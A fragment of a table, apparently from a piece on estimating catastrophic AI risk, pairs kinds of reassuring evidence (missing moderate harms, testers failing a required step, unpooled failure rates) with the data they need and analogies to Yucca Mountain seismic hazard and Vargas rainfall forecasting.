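| No moderate harms in a period when the model expected at least three | Complete reports of moderate harms, and the amount of use | Yucca Mountain, where balanced rocks survived shaking that should have toppled them |
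| Well-resourced testers, with safeguards switched off, keep failing at a step that every route to the catastrophe requires | Repeated trials with each new generation of AI | Yucca Mountain, where the strength of rock limits the shaking it can transmit |
| Far fewer smaller harms occur than forecasters predicted | Dated probabilities for several hundred largely independent harms | Vargas, where only many gauges could show whether the Bayesian prediction was too wide |
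| The high estimate mostly disappears once analysts stop pooling systems with permanently different failure rates | Incident rates for each model and type of use | Yucca Mountain, where pooled records gave every site a chance of shaking like the worst one |
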